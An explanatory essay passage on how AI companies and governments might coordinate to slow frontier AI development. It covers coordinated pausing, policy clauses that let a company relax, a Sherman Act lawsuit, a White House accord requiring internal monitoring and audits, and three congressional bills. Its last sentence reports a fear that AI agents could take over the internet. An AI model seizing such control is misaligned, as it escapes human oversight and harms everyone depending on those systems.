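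The 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme in which test results, rather than a signed pledge, trigger a pause. When a developer's model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, the developer pauses certain research, and the others, once notified, pause related work. They resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. Because its rivals stop too, a company loses less by admitting a failure than it would by stopping alone, but a company tempted to continue would still do better to hide the failure.

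### Clauses that loosen a company's own rules

Some company safety policies contain the opposite condition, under which the company restrains itself from the start but may relax if a rival does not restrain itself. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 to separate what it would do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

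Such a clause makes restraint less dangerous for a willing company, which can stop restraining itself once it learns that it is alone. This raises S, the payoff from restraining while others race, so the company needs less confidence at the start that others will restrain themselves. But the company itself judges whether a rival has fallen short. It can make a mistake even if it is honest, and if it is tempted to race, it will be quick to decide that a rival has fallen short.

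One company's use of its clause can also trigger another's. If Z has no policy and releases a model without safeguards, X may relax its rules, and Y can then cite both companies to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's conditions would slow this down, particularly the public acknowledgement, because rivals could dispute the reason for the change before copying it. Anthropic recently moved in the opposite direction, raising the standard for its next model in November even though no rival had agreed to match it.

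Amodei also describes how good practice can spread without a contract. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says the other companies then become much more interested in it. Safer conduct brings talent and customers, which raises the payoff C or lowers the payoff T. Amodei admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if the best current practice is still badly inadequate, drawing rivals into a race on safety and a race on capabilities at the same time isn't worth it.

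### The antitrust obstacle

Unlike states, companies can write a contract with a penalty and ask a court to enforce it. If X, Y and Z each put up a deposit, and a company that cheated had an even chance of losing it, a deposit worth 2 would cancel the gain of 1 from cheating. But American courts won't enforce a contract that breaks competition law, and an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

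Amodei foresaw the antitrust problem and wrote in September that the government should mediate talks between companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law to begin, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

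On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. They want an injunction and triple damages. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests almost entirely on public statements, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the law might be an obstacle. They also cite a remark by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

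According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. They count the employees' July statement among the early signs of an agreement. Public promises that depend on one another are a good way for companies to solve an assurance problem, but they are also good evidence of an agreement.

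The lawsuit's obvious weakness is that nobody agreed on a speed. That is also discouraging for anyone hoping for a slowdown. The vaguer the leaders' statements were, the harder it is to prove that they made a deal, and the less each of them learned about what the others would do.

Altman and Amodei may both be right, because they were partly discussing different things. Companies can hire evaluators, strengthen their security and publish test results without any agreement among themselves. Shared testing methods also look fairly safe under the Sherman Act. A joint limit on how fast models improve is much closer to what the Act forbids, and Amodei's request mattered most for such a limit. The steps companies can take without waiting are therefore mostly those that require them to give up the least.

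Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss the pace of development could also use the meetings to protect their profits. A waiver would be harder to abuse if it covered only published agreements and required officials to attend the meetings. A limit set by Congress would avoid the problem more cleanly, because each company would be obeying the government rather than keeping a bargain with its rivals. Companies are allowed to lobby for such a law together.

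### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under the accord, as Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

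1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the other three.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

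The accord has some merit as an answer to an assurance problem. Google and Meta signed the accord after staying out of the Paris Call, and all six companies made the same promise in public on the same day. Outside auditors could also give each company better evidence about the others than press releases do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the White House's SI Force had set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

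But the promise concerns controls, not speed, so a company could satisfy all four layers while training new models as fast as its chips allowed. An auditor who found a failure would report it to the company's board, but the company would have no legal duty to act on the report. Trump's signature also doesn't protect the companies' meetings from antitrust law. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that informal approval by officials gives no immunity.

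### Three proposals in Congress

Anthropic had asked for stronger government powers before the accord. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it proposed letting the government stop, or at least discourage, companies from deploying models that could well cause a catastrophe. Amodei's November essay proposes letting the government block training and internal use as well.

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, none of which had become law. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

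| | Legal force | What companies would have to do | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None directly |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Law if passed, but no binding federal safety standards | Undergo evaluations | The government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Law if passed | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Could delay releases |
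| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy; discussion draft) | Law if passed | Admit government evaluators and accept liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act has the clearest penalty for a company that wants to sell a model early, but it would do less about a company that keeps its best model for internal use and builds the next one with it. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the enforcement problem described above, because its limit on capability growth would cover that company too, and on-site evaluators might notice a breach. Liability would make racing more expensive, but only where a model harms someone and a court can trace the harm.

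A limit on speed still needs a definition. Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", which would be difficult for a regulator to judge. The AI Futures Project prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily, although better algorithms would gradually weaken the cap. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, before any international deal. American companies could then slow down together for about as long as their lead over China lasts.

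Passing any of these laws will be hard while Trump opposes new AI rules, since Congress would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, which would be the middle of 2028 even if it were enacted in January 2027. In September 2026, Amodei feared that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, well before those measures would apply.
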